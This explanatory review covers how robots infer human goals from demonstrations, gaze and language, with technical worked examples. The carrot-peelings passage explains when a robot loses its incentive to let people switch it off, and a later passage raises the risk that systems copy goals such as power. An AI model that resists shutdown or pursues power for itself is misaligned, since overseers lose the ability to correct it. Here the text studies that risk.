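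An inequality rules out some rewards but usually leaves more than one. In the kitchen example, let k be the value of a clean-looking counter, s the value of safe food, and c the effort of wiping. Wiping is the best choice whenever k + s ≥ c. If c is 1, this holds whether the woman cares only about looks (k = 3, s = 0) or only about safety (k = 0, s = 3). A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then wiping is as good as any other action.

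The robot's behavior in other situations would depend on which of these rewards it adopted. If the reward were only for looks, the robot would scrub a stained shelf that nobody puts food on and ignore a spotless counter that had held raw chicken a minute earlier. If the reward were only for safety, it would clean the counter and leave the shelf stained.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a robot often doesn't need the one true reward, because every plausible candidate may lead to the same actions in a given application. A robot that only ever wipes this counter before this woman chops vegetables doesn't need to know which candidate is correct. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot uses the inferred reward somewhere new, which is the main reason to infer a reward.

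### People who make mistakes

The example so far assumes that the woman pursues her reward perfectly. Real people forget, hurry and misjudge risks, so an observer has to infer both the reward and how well the person pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second part the planner, a function p that turns a reward into behavior and includes all of the person's biases.

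They prove that if the planner can be anything, every reward fits every behavior. The proof takes one line. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway. Three very different people could therefore all wipe the counter:

| Person | Reward for wiping first | Reward for chopping at once | How she chooses | What she does | What a robot would do to maximize her reward |
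|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | wipes | wipe |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | wipes | never wipe |
| Fixed routine | 0 | 0 | ignores rewards | wipes | anything |

The usual way to break such a tie is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a given planner and reward. This doesn't break the tie between the rational woman and the anti-rational one. Their programs are almost equally long, because changing the signs of both the reward and the planner turns one into the other.

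Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong answer. Specifying the fixed routine takes little more than describing the behavior itself, while a realistic account of a person takes much more because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details.

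This last step is weaker than the others. The paper proves that the odd explanations are among the simplest, but only argues that realistic ones are much more complex. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest program.

If nothing narrows down the rewards, a robot could incur a large loss whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that for any policy, some reward makes the loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

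Nobody believes that people wipe counters because they hate clean counters. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that this common-sense belief is the observer's assumption, which no recording could establish. The possibility that people are following a fixed routine is harder to dismiss. Many people wipe a counter from habit, without minding much whether it is clean, and a robot that mistook the habit for a strong preference could put a lot of effort into something its owner hardly cares about.

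### Watching people in many environments

An observer who saw the woman in many kitchens could rule out many of the rewards that fit her behavior in one. If she wipes a counter that looks clean after raw chicken has been on it, she probably cares about germs. If she ignores a coffee stain on a part of the counter she isn't using, she probably doesn't care much about looks.

Amin and Singh turn this idea into a theorem. They first set aside differences between rewards that never affect behavior, such as adding the same amount to every state's reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The remaining ambiguity comes from having too few observations. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and that path passes through another square y. The agent may value only x, or it may value y a little too. Moving the walls can distinguish these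 cases. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, then it must value y.

An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need surprisingly few rearrangements to learn an agent's goal. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each time, to find the best and worst states. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches measures the value of that state, and the experimenter can do this for all states at once. With 1,000 states, fewer than 30 rearrangements would determine every value to within one percent of the range between worst and best.

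Later work shows that even fewer environments can be enough under other assumptions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant when people choose with a known kind of randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers methods with mathematical guarantees for choosing which environments to show a person when demonstrations are expensive.

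These theorems require the same reward in every environment. The large collections of first-person video cover thousands of homes and workplaces, but different homes usually contain different people. If one person wipes only after handling chicken and another wipes only visible stains, their videos can't be treated as demonstrations of a single reward. Nobody chose these environments to separate one goal from another, and Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to suppose that a learner can change a person's surroundings at will.

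The camera also misses some of what people respond to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the features available to the learner inevitably leave out things the expert cared about. If the woman wiped the counter because it smelled of fish, more kitchen video wouldn't reveal the reason.

Even perfect coverage would not reveal the goal if the person might make mistakes. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, no number of kitchens can rule out the anti-rational woman with reward −R, because she makes the same choice as the rational one in every kitchen. More kitchens can rule out a simple routine such as "always wipe", but not a longer one that lists what to do in each kitchen.

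### Assuming that people are partly rational

Most methods therefore assume that people usually choose well but sometimes slip. Suppose wiping is better than not wiping by an amount v. A common model gives the probability of wiping as

P(wipe) = e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + 1)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never errs. If β = 1 and v = 2, she wipes 88 percent of the time. An observer who sees her skip the wiping one day in eight can then treat this as a lapse and still conclude that she prefers a clean counter.

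The anti-rational explanation remains possible, since β = −1 and v = −2 also give 88 percent. Requiring β to be positive rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a requirement a normative assumption, because it expresses a belief about what counts as roughly rational behavior and can't be learned from observation alone.

Another ambiguity remains even with the requirement. If β = 2 and v = 1, she again wipes 88 percent of the time, so the robot can't tell from her behavior whether she is careful and has a mild preference or is less careful and has a strong one. This does no harm if she is equally careful about everything, because the robot can still compare her preferences. But if she is careful when wiping and careless when chopping, the robot will underestimate how much she wants to avoid cutting her fingers.

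The model also assumes that every error is random, but many human errors are systematic. If the woman never washes her hands after touching raw chicken because she doesn't know the risk, the model infers that she prefers not to wash them. Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but each works only if that bias caused the error.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, take a more modest approach that doesn't use rewards. They assume that each recorded action is the action the person meant plus some error, and that all of a teacher's examples come from a simple, consistent policy. During training, their method, Counter-BC, can shift each action by up to a set distance if this makes the whole set of demonstrations more consistent. In one test, people taught a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes missed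 the puck. Counter-BC learned to hit it more reliably than methods that copied the recorded actions.

Favoring simple policies helps here, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Counter-BC is limited to actions close to those the person took. It can correct a swing that misses the puck by a few centimeters, but it could not identify that the player was letting a child win. Allowing larger changes to the actions produces simpler policies that depart further from the demonstrations.

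Sagheb and Losey also say the method suits teachers who share an intent. That is reasonable when everyone is teaching the same air hockey shot. But in natural kitchen recordings, one person might wipe harder because chicken juice had dried before the camera was on, and a method that relies on consistency could remove the extra effort as noise.

### Letting the robot ask or be taught

Methods that learn only from observation assume the woman doesn't know that a robot is learning from her. But she could explain why she wipes the counter, or show the robot one that doesn't need wiping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both are scored by the person's reward, which only the person knows. The robot therefore gains by learning what she wants, and she gains by teaching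 it.

An example from the paper shows why teaching differs from doing a job well. While a robot watches, a woman can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the woman, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so without the robot she would make two staples. A robot that expects her to make the pair she values most would conclude from two staples that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

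If the robot also knows that she might teach in this way, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51. These totals are equal at the lower limit, θ = 41/92.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot watched a path across a grid and then had to find the rewarding areas itself. In one example, the expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teaching path visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots that learned from teaching paths inferred the reward more accurately and lost less reward when they acted on what they had inferred. Software generated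 both kinds of path, so the result shows what ideal teaching could achieve but not how well people would teach.

In the simulation, the robot also did best when it assumed people were moderately rational. It could learn nothing from the path if it assumed random behavior. When it assumed perfect behavior, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the teacher had no way to tell it which one was right.

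A robot that knows it is uncertain also has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is about to throw away carrot peelings. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the woman wants them thrown away, which would be worth 1 to her, and a 30 percent chance that she is saving them for soup, in which case the loss would be 1. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it lets her stop it, and she does so only when she wants to keep the peelings, the expected value is 0.7. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Stuart Russell describes the general result that such a robot has an incentive to let people switch it off, as long as it is unsure what they will choose. The incentive goes away if the robot becomes certain, even if it is wrong, and weakens if she often stops the robot by mistake.

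A robot still needs assumptions when a person teaches it or answers its questions. In the game, the woman knows her own reward, and the true reward is among those the robot considers. Real people are less sure of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their values, so a robot has to decide how to interpret answers as well as actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that they model both players as if someone had programmed them with a shared plan, which is clearly impossible with a human.

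Most of this is impossible with stored video, because the people in it can't answer questions. Seamstresses wearing cameras on an ordinary shift are trying to sew, and have no reason to make their purposes obvious. A company that commissions recordings could ask people to make their purposes clear as they film. The woman might film herself wiping a counter before putting carrots on it, then leaving the same counter unwiped when she is only putting down sealed jars. These two clips would reveal more about her purpose than another hundred clips of wiping, though only for the alternatives she thought to show.

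### Wanting coffee for someone else

A robot that correctly infers a person's goal could still adopt that goal in the wrong way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should then make coffee for them rather than want coffee for itself.

In his talk, Russell, one of the paper's authors, distinguishes common goals from indexical ones. A common goal can be met by anyone. If someone paints a wall, everyone who wanted it painted is happy, whoever did the work. An indexical goal depends on who has it. Russell wants to drink coffee himself, and a robot that drinks it does nothing for him. He thinks it could become extremely dangerous for capable systems to pick up indexical goals by imitation, because people also want things like power and status for themselves. He concludes that imitation learning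 is not alignment.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximize the person's reward, and the robot learns only what that reward is. This keeps it from adopting the person's goals as its own. Behavior cloning doesn't separate the robot's objective from the person's. First-person video shows every action from the viewpoint of the person who benefits from it. In a clip of a woman drinking coffee, her hand brings the cup towards the camera, and a policy that copied the whole clip would lift the coffee to its own camera.

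At present this failure would be obvious and fairly harmless, and a developer could fix it by ending the clip when the cup reaches the table. A policy can copy a drinking movement without having the goal of drinking coffee, and no result from the robots trained on first-person video shows one pursuing human goals for itself. Russell's larger worry applies to systems that learn goals and plan how to achieve them. A less dramatic version of the problem could arise sooner. If workers in the recordings always take the sharpest scissors or the best-lit place at the table, a robot trained on those recordings might do the same and leave the people it works for with worse tools and places.

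The person in the video also isn't usually the person the robot will serve. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's proposal that machines should learn to predict each person's preferences, and treat those predictions as uncertain, instead of being given one set of values for everyone. By that standard, a robot that understood the woman's goals perfectly would still know little about a new owner who never cooks with meat and wants the counter left alone. The recordings could still provide a reasonable first guess if the robot keeps learning from its owner.

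### How infants read intent

People constantly judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from their theorem that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. Experiments with infants provide some evidence of how early such assumptions might appear.

In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with a toy. In one case, the adult tried to pull apart a small dumbbell, but a hand slipped off the end. Many of the infants then pulled the toy apart, although they had never seen anyone do it. Behavior cloning on the same scene would train a policy to let its hand slip. The experiment is often taken as evidence that infants copy what a person was trying to do. A simpler possibility is that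 the adult's hands drew attention to the ends of the toy, and pulling was the obvious thing to try.

György Gergely and colleagues (2002) studied how 14-month-olds use context when they imitate an adult. The adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while her hands were either free on the table or busy holding a blanket around her. Infants copied the head touch more often when her hands were free, since she presumably had some reason to use her head. When her hands were busy she had no other option, so an infant with free hands would have no reason to copy her. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had weighed whether the action made sense.

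*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* repeated the experiment and found the same difference, then added two conditions to test another explanation. The odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket may have distracted infants from what she did with her head.

| Condition | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| hands busy | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| hands busy, after infants had become familiar with the situation | 11 of 15 (73%) |
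| hands free, with an added distraction | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Familiarity completely removed the effect of busy hands. This is hard to explain if the infants were reasoning about why she used her head, because her hands were just as busy as before. The distraction result is weaker evidence, since 8 of 15 lies between the two original results and the groups are small.

A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, didn't find the original difference. In that study, 10 of 20 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 did when they were visible. With so few infants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the difference it did find was the opposite of what Gergely's explanation predicts.

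Psychologists also disagree about what should replace it. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, discuss a rival theory in which infants copy an action when their own posture resembles the adult's and the action has a visible effect, such as a light coming on. They argue that the experimental results behind this theory have other possible explanations.

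The infants who copied the head touch also pressed the lamp with their hands. They evidently knew an easier way to turn on the light but copied the odd one too, much as older people copy needless actions. So the head-touch studies are weak evidence that infants can infer a purpose from context, and they give robot developers no ready method for doing it. To reason as Gergely supposed, a robot would already have to know that people normally use their hands and that someone clutching a blanket can't easily do so. Language or gaze might supply some of that knowledge, but the head movement doesn't.

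## What gaze, language and mistakes reveal about intent

When the woman in the kitchen wipes her counter, she looks at the damp patch before her hand reaches it. She may also say what she is doing, and sometimes she misses a spot and goes back to it. Developers now use gaze, speech and mistakes like these to train robots. All three narrow down what she intended, but they reveal more about her immediate target and the outcome she wants than about her purpose or the limits she observes.

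### Gaze as a point in the image

In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a robot model around the tendency of people's eyes to move before their hands. They pooled 13 collections of first-person human recordings, totaling more than 150 million frames. They removed quick eye jumps and unreliable measurements, then grouped the remaining data into stable points of attention. The model treats each point as the person's intention and represents it as one pixel position in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

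The model predicts the point first and the movement second:

π(a, i | o, s, g) = π(i | o, g) · π(a | i, o, s, g)

Here o is the camera image, g the instruction, s the current position of the hand or robot, i the gaze point and a the coming movements. Given a picture of the kitchen and the instruction "wipe the counter", the model predicts where a person would look and then generates a movement that fits that gaze point. The robot demonstrations contain no gaze data, so the model learns to predict gaze from human data and then applies this to the robot's camera images.

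On six real tasks, GazeVLA's average success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of π0.5. But π0.5 learned these tasks only from robot demonstrations, while GazeVLA also had 100 or 200 human demonstrations of each. A test of picking up and placing fruit separates the effect of gaze from that of the human data:

| Version of GazeVLA | Familiar conditions | New positions, fruits or scenes |
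|---|---|---|
| full model | 19 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| same data, no gaze prediction | 16 of 20 | 16 of 30 |
| no human demonstrations of the task | 17 of 20 | 10 of 30 |
| no human video in the first stage of training | 13 of 20 | 3 of 30 |

Most of the benefit came from the human recordings. Predicting gaze added a little more, but with so few attempts, that gain could be due to chance.

Another experiment shows that the point does affect what the robot does. The robot had to put four fruits on a plate, one after another. It succeeded in 65 percent of attempts with either its own predicted points or a real person's gaze, 50 percent with points from a general vision-language model, and 25 percent with random points. The vision-language model could find the fruit accurately, but its points didn't precede the action as human gaze does. Moving the point to a different fruit made the robot grasp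 that one.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support the claim that gaze helps a robot pick its next target. That is narrower than their description of the work as moving from "learning what humans do to understanding why they do it". The woman would look at the same damp patch whether she cared about germs or appearances. She might look at a bottle of bleach because she wants to use it, or to check that it is well away from the carrots. The gaze in the task-specific recordings was also partly staged, because the researchers asked people to focus on relevant objects and move like robots.

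Head movement is a related clue to intent. *ActiveScale* (Zhou, Pang et al., 2026) uses about 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings to teach a robot when to move its camera. The rationale is that people move their heads to search for things and to see around obstacles. A wearer who leans over to look inside a cabinet shows that she needs to know what is in it, but not why.

### What HumanCOIN and HEIR label as intent

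Two recent datasets use the word "intent" for quite different things. In HumanCOIN, it means the hidden state z behind the wearer's actions, and Wu and colleagues treat each sensor reading m as an incomplete measurement of it:

m = f(z, o) + ε

The function f picks out the part of the state the sensor can detect, and ε is noise. A policy trained on this data can use the readings but not the state itself, and no label records that she wants to keep germs off the carrots.

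Most of HumanCOIN's gaze data is estimated from the headband video. These estimates can direct a policy's attention to a useful part of the image, but they can't reveal anything about a particular wearer that the video doesn't already contain, such as an unexpected glance at the clock.

In *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), intent means a request that someone makes to a robot. The team recorded 17 people wearing eye-tracking glasses as they asked a robot, controlled by a remote operator, for help around a staged home. These requests were often difficult because the person could see things that the robot couldn't. For each of 1,836 requests, annotators used the speech, gaze and video to label the task, the objects to handle, the people or places involved in the goal, and the planned steps. If someone said "bring me that" while looking at a sponge, the label might be to fetch the sponge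 from the sink and hand it to them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a general vision-language model, Gemma 4, could infer these labels from different inputs.

| What the model received | Object locations correct | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| the words of the request | 20% | 30% |
| plus the robot's camera view | 55% | 64% |
| plus the person's camera view | 71% | 72% |
| plus a mark at the center of the person's view | 71% | 75% |
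| plus the person's measured gaze instead of that mark | 78% | 78% |

The mark in the center is a useful control because people tend to face what they are looking at. Measured gaze did better than the mark, especially at locating objects, but the two camera views contributed more than gaze did. These labels cover the target and the outcome well, but they have no separate field for why the person wants the sponge or what the robot should avoid on the way. A robot that understands a request must also carry it out, and when the researchers combined their chosen models on a real robot, it completed 5 of 27 requests.

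Gaze is most useful when a person uses it to point. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a user choose an object by looking at it while stating the task in words. In a test with similar pieces of bread, the robot went for the right one in 98 percent of 50 attempts. Three language-based methods managed 28 to 40 percent, even with the most specific instruction available. With cups, however, one of the language-based methods did slightly better than gaze, at 96 percent against 92. The user in these tests knows that the robot is following her gaze and can look again if it chooses wrongly, but a seamstress whose glances end up in a training set can't correct the robot's reading of them.

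### What descriptions of steps add

Words can express an outcome, such as "put the necklace in the jewelry box", or a limit, such as "keep the chicken away from the carrots", which a gaze point can't. But the descriptions that accompany human video mostly record what happened. Kareer and colleagues' annotators, for instance, described the actions of each arm. Such descriptions can't include reasons the annotators didn't know.

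Such descriptions don't seem to explain how the robot learned to sort eggs by color in Kareer and colleagues' experiment. Their model can work at two levels. The upper level writes the next step in words, and the lower level turns those words into movement. The researchers ran the egg test without the upper level, so they conclude that the sorting must have transferred through the prediction of movements. The robot could have learned to carry a brown egg towards one carton and a white egg towards the other without producing a sentence about color. The descriptions may still have helped during training, but the experiment didn't test this.

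For the spice rack and the dresser, the researchers tested the two levels separately, and the robot did best when both had learned from human video. When only the upper level had, the lower level, which controls movement, followed instructions incorrectly. If the instruction was to pick up a spice bottle, the robot sometimes went for bottles that were already on the tray. When only the lower level had, the upper level kept repeating the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so, which blocked the rest of the task. So the descriptions helped with these tasks, provided the lower level had also learned what they meant in that room.

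### When the image gives the instruction away

A policy can also do well while ignoring its instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a demonstration contains many images but usually only one instruction. If a drawer appears only in demonstrations of opening it, the policy can infer the task from the image alone.

They measured this by training a program to guess the instruction from a single image. One of their datasets came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and had ten instructions. If all ten were equally likely, the uncertainty would be ln 10, or about 2.3. After the program saw one image, the uncertainty was 0.0000000016.

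The effect on training follows from an identity in information theory. Writing H for uncertainty,

H(a | o) − H(a | o, g) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a) ≤ H(g | o)

The left side is how much the instruction can lower the minimum behavior-cloning loss when the policy already has the image. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains after seeing the image. In LIBERO the right side is almost zero, so a policy that ignores the instruction can reach nearly the same loss as one that uses it, and training does little to make the policy use it.

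Xu and colleagues then tested several models on LIBERO-PRO, which changes one thing at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Original tasks | Reworded instruction | Different target object | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 96 | 1 | 17 |
| BayesVLA, with extra pretraining | 99 | 98 | 10 | 21 |

A policy that ignored every word would still pass the test with reworded instructions, so those scores don't show that the models understand language. Naming a different object in the same scene is a much better test, and the three earlier models almost always failed it. Some of these failures may reflect poor grasping rather than ignored words. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, π0 often chose the wrong object, while π0.5 more often understood the instruction but failed to grasp the object.

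Xu and colleagues' own model, BayesVLA, first learns which movements make sense from images alone. They then freeze most of that part and train additional layers that receive the instruction. Because the first part has already learned what it can from images, the new layers have to use the instruction to improve much further. This raised success with a different target to only 10 percent, which they attribute to the small variety of instructions in LIBERO. On a more varied dataset of their own, BayesVLA reached 84 percent with familiar objects, against 48 percent for π0.5.

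These are simulated robot demonstrations, but first-person human video can have the same weakness. If every clip of a cloth beside a damp patch comes with the words "wipe the counter", a robot could learn to wipe whenever it sees the two together, even after its owner tells it to leave the counter alone. Developers can easily check for this by keeping the image and changing the instruction. Li and colleagues show examples in which GazeVLA's predicted point moves when the instruction changes, but they give no success rate for this check.

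### Scoring progress from video

Another approach uses video to learn a score for how close a task is to completion. VIP, a method from 2022, trains a network on human video to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between its list and the goal image's list shrinks as the task progresses. The reward for a movement is how much it reduces that distance.

Suppose the goal image shows a clean, dry counter. The damp counter is 8 away from that image, the half-wiped counter is 5 away and the finished one is 1 away. The first half of the wiping earns a reward of 3 and the second half earns 4, for a total of 7. A robot could earn the same reward with movements quite unlike the woman's, so the reward captures the outcome better than behavior cloning does.

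But the score measures only whether the scene looks finished. If the robot wiped the counter with a cloth that had just soaked up chicken juice, the images could be the same and the robot would still score 7. The last image of a video may also not show the goal, for instance if the woman stopped halfway to answer the door. Wu and colleagues make a related point about models that predict future images. When a person fails or gives up, the future images won't show the result she was trying to achieve.

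Judging whether a step is complete is hard even when it doesn't depend on something invisible, such as germs. Zhang and colleagues trained models to decide whether a robot should continue its current step, switch to the next one or stop. The best model made the right decision 83 percent of the time. When it was time to switch, the model also had to state what should be true after the next step, and on this it scored only 37 out of 100. Written conditions could in principle include things a camera can't see, such as the cloth being clean, but only if someone thinks to write them down.

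### Working out what a slip was meant to be

A mistake shows what someone did not mean to do, provided the robot can recognize it as a mistake. Counter-BC, the method that can shift each recorded action by up to a set distance Δ, doesn't need anyone to label the mistakes. Its training penalty for one moment is

H(π̂) − log Z

where Z is the probability that the policy gives to the whole allowed range, and H(π̂) is how undecided the policy is among the actions within it. The penalty is smallest when the policy confidently chooses one action in the range. It doesn't have to be the action that the person took.

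Suppose an air hockey player makes four attempts in almost the same situation, moving the paddle sideways at speeds of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the slow attempt misses the puck. With Δ = 0.4, the value Sagheb and Losey used in most of their tests, a policy could output nearly 0.5 every time and treat the slow attempt as a slip. But the formula gives the same low penalty to any consistent speed between 0.1 and 0.5. The speed the robot learns therefore depends on examples from similar situations, because the method doesn't take into account whether the player hit the puck.

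Counter-BC still worked well on a real robot arm. Twenty people each played for two minutes with a joystick, and the researchers trained policies on samples amounting to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than plain behavior cloning and two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. On a standard dataset of six operators of varying skill moving a can with a robot arm, its success rate was 21 percent higher, in relative terms, than plain behavior cloning's.

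To choose Δ, the designer has to assume how far people's actions stray from what they meant. Sagheb and Losey recommend 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for beginners. If Δ is much too large, the robot can do worse than with plain behavior cloning. They also advise a smaller Δ where similar actions have different meanings. This applies to the limits people observe, since stopping the cloth just short of the homework may be only a few centimeters from pushing the homework into the sink.

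When demonstrators have different goals, Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to learn only one of those goals. If most camera wearers used bleach near food and a few took care not to, the method could treat that care as an error.

### What successful recordings hide

People mostly respect limits by not doing things, so a thousand clips of the woman wiping an empty counter give no evidence that she would never sweep papers into the sink. A clip of her taking a longer path around her daughter's homework is some evidence. A clip in which the cloth catches the homework and she snatches it up and dries it is much better evidence, because it shows both the limit and how much it matters to her.

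A company that pays only for clean demonstrations would probably discard that last clip. If the clip were kept, behavior cloning would copy the slip along with the recovery. The clip is useful only if something marks the first movement as a mistake, such as the labels in HoloAssist or the woman saying "oh no".

Brain signals might eventually do this automatically. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that the brain produces a distinct response within milliseconds of an error, before any outside feedback. They include brain recordings in HumanCOIN partly to study how people monitor errors during manual work. However, wearable sensors still produce noisier signals than recordings of people sitting in a laboratory. Even a clear signal would show only that the woman noticed something wrong, and the robot would still have to work out whether she minded the wet paper or the missed spot.

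### A test that separates copying from understanding

A direct way to test whether a robot has learned the goal is to change the situation so that repeating the demonstrated movement would defeat that goal. Suppose a robot has learned from clips in which people wipe a counter with a clean cloth and then chop carrots on it. In the test, the only cloth on the counter is covered in grease, and clean ones are in a drawer. A robot that copies the movement will spread grease over the counter, while one that has learned to get the counter clean should rinse the cloth, fetch another or ask for help.

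The researchers would first have to check that the robot can open the drawer and rinse a cloth when told to. Otherwise a failure might mean only that the robot lacks the skill. They should also include cases where the grease doesn't matter, such as wiping an old workbench before throwing it away, because a robot that avoids every dirty cloth may have learned a new visual cue instead of a purpose.

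Some existing tests do part of this. LIBERO-PRO tests the immediate target by moving the objects so that the original movement no longer reaches them. The best model in Xu and colleagues' comparison succeeded in only 21 percent of these attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe WatchAct, a simulated benchmark that starts from videos of people and scores a robot's plan separately from its ability to carry out a correct plan. This would help to tell a misunderstood goal from a clumsy movement.

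The bookshelf experiment comes closer to testing whether a robot has learned the goal, because pulling a book out horizontally knocks down whatever is lying on top of it. But the training data included both kinds of pull, so a robot can pass by learning which movement goes with which picture. A test can show that the robot has learned the goal only if it uses a change that the training data doesn't show how to handle.

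## Habits and social norms that robots copy

A robot that fetches a clean cloth instead of spreading grease with a dirty one has probably learned that wiping is meant to clean. It may also have learned unintended habits from the same recordings, such as always wiping with the right hand or leaning across whoever is sitting at the table. Checking whether the counter is clean won't reveal these habits.

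### Skill, habit, norm and value

A task requires skills but not habits. People usually follow a norm because of a value, something they care about, and that value may require a different action when the situation changes. Movements that come from skills, habits, norms or values can look the same on video.

Most cooks stir a pot with the right hand. This is usually just a habit, since the soup comes out the same either way. But using the right hand is part of the skill of cutting with right-handed scissors, because they cut badly in the left hand. In parts of South Asia and the Middle East, serving food with the right hand is a social norm.

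Tasting soup from the spoon is harder to classify. Checking the salt is part of cooking well, but many home cooks also have a habit of putting the same spoon back in the pot, which a restaurant kitchen would forbid. A robot can't taste, so if it copied the whole movement, it would lift the spoon, pause, and return it to the pot for no reason.

Stepping back when someone reaches across is a norm, and the value behind it is concern for the other person. If a cook is holding a pan of hot oil, following the norm could hurt that person, because stepping back quickly might spill the oil. A considerate cook would stand still and say something, but a robot that had learned only the movement would step back as usual.

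### Why copying a skill can copy a habit

Behavior cloning penalizes a policy for leaving out a cook's tasting just as it does for leaving out the stirring. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) point out in *OSIL* that ordinary imitation methods assume the demonstrations are safe, so if some are not, the policy can learn the unsafe behavior too.

The argument works best for habits that follow a visible cue. The policy can learn to taste the soup as easily as any other step if cooks always taste it when it bubbles. If they taste at random moments, the most likely next action is still to keep stirring, so the policy will rarely taste.

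People copy needless actions too. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then put it through an opening in the front to get the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the top hole led nowhere, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

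Psychologists call this copying of unnecessary steps overimitation, and they disagree about its cause. One explanation is that children take an adult's deliberate actions to be the proper way of doing something. That would help them learn norms, many of which have no visible physical effect. Behavior cloning also trains robots to copy unnecessary steps, but simply because the steps are in the demonstrations. This happens even when the video shows, as clearly as the transparent box did, that a step achieves nothing.

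### Robots that learned to pull back

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that a robot can learn how to behave around people from demonstrations. The dataset contains 164 hours of a two-armed robot working at a table across from a person. The policies learned from teleoperated demonstrations, not from first-person human video. The person wore a head camera, but the experiments didn't use its footage.

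For four tasks, the researchers also recorded demonstrations with nobody on the other side of the table. They trained two existing models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations either with or without a person, then tested all the policies with a person present. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished its part of the task, followed any cues the person gave, and never touched the person or anything they were holding. The table shows the results for π0.5, with 20 attempts per task.

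| Task | What the person does | Success after training with a person present | Compared with training without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cans | picks up bottles from the same area | 65% | higher |
| Pack a box | packs another box beside it | 85% | higher |
| Store bread | points to one of four containers | 70% | higher |
| Serve a donut | points to one of four donuts | 95% | about the same |
| Lift dishes | lays a napkin underneath | 95% | needs a person |
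| Dust a shelf | lifts objects out of the way | 45% | needs a person |

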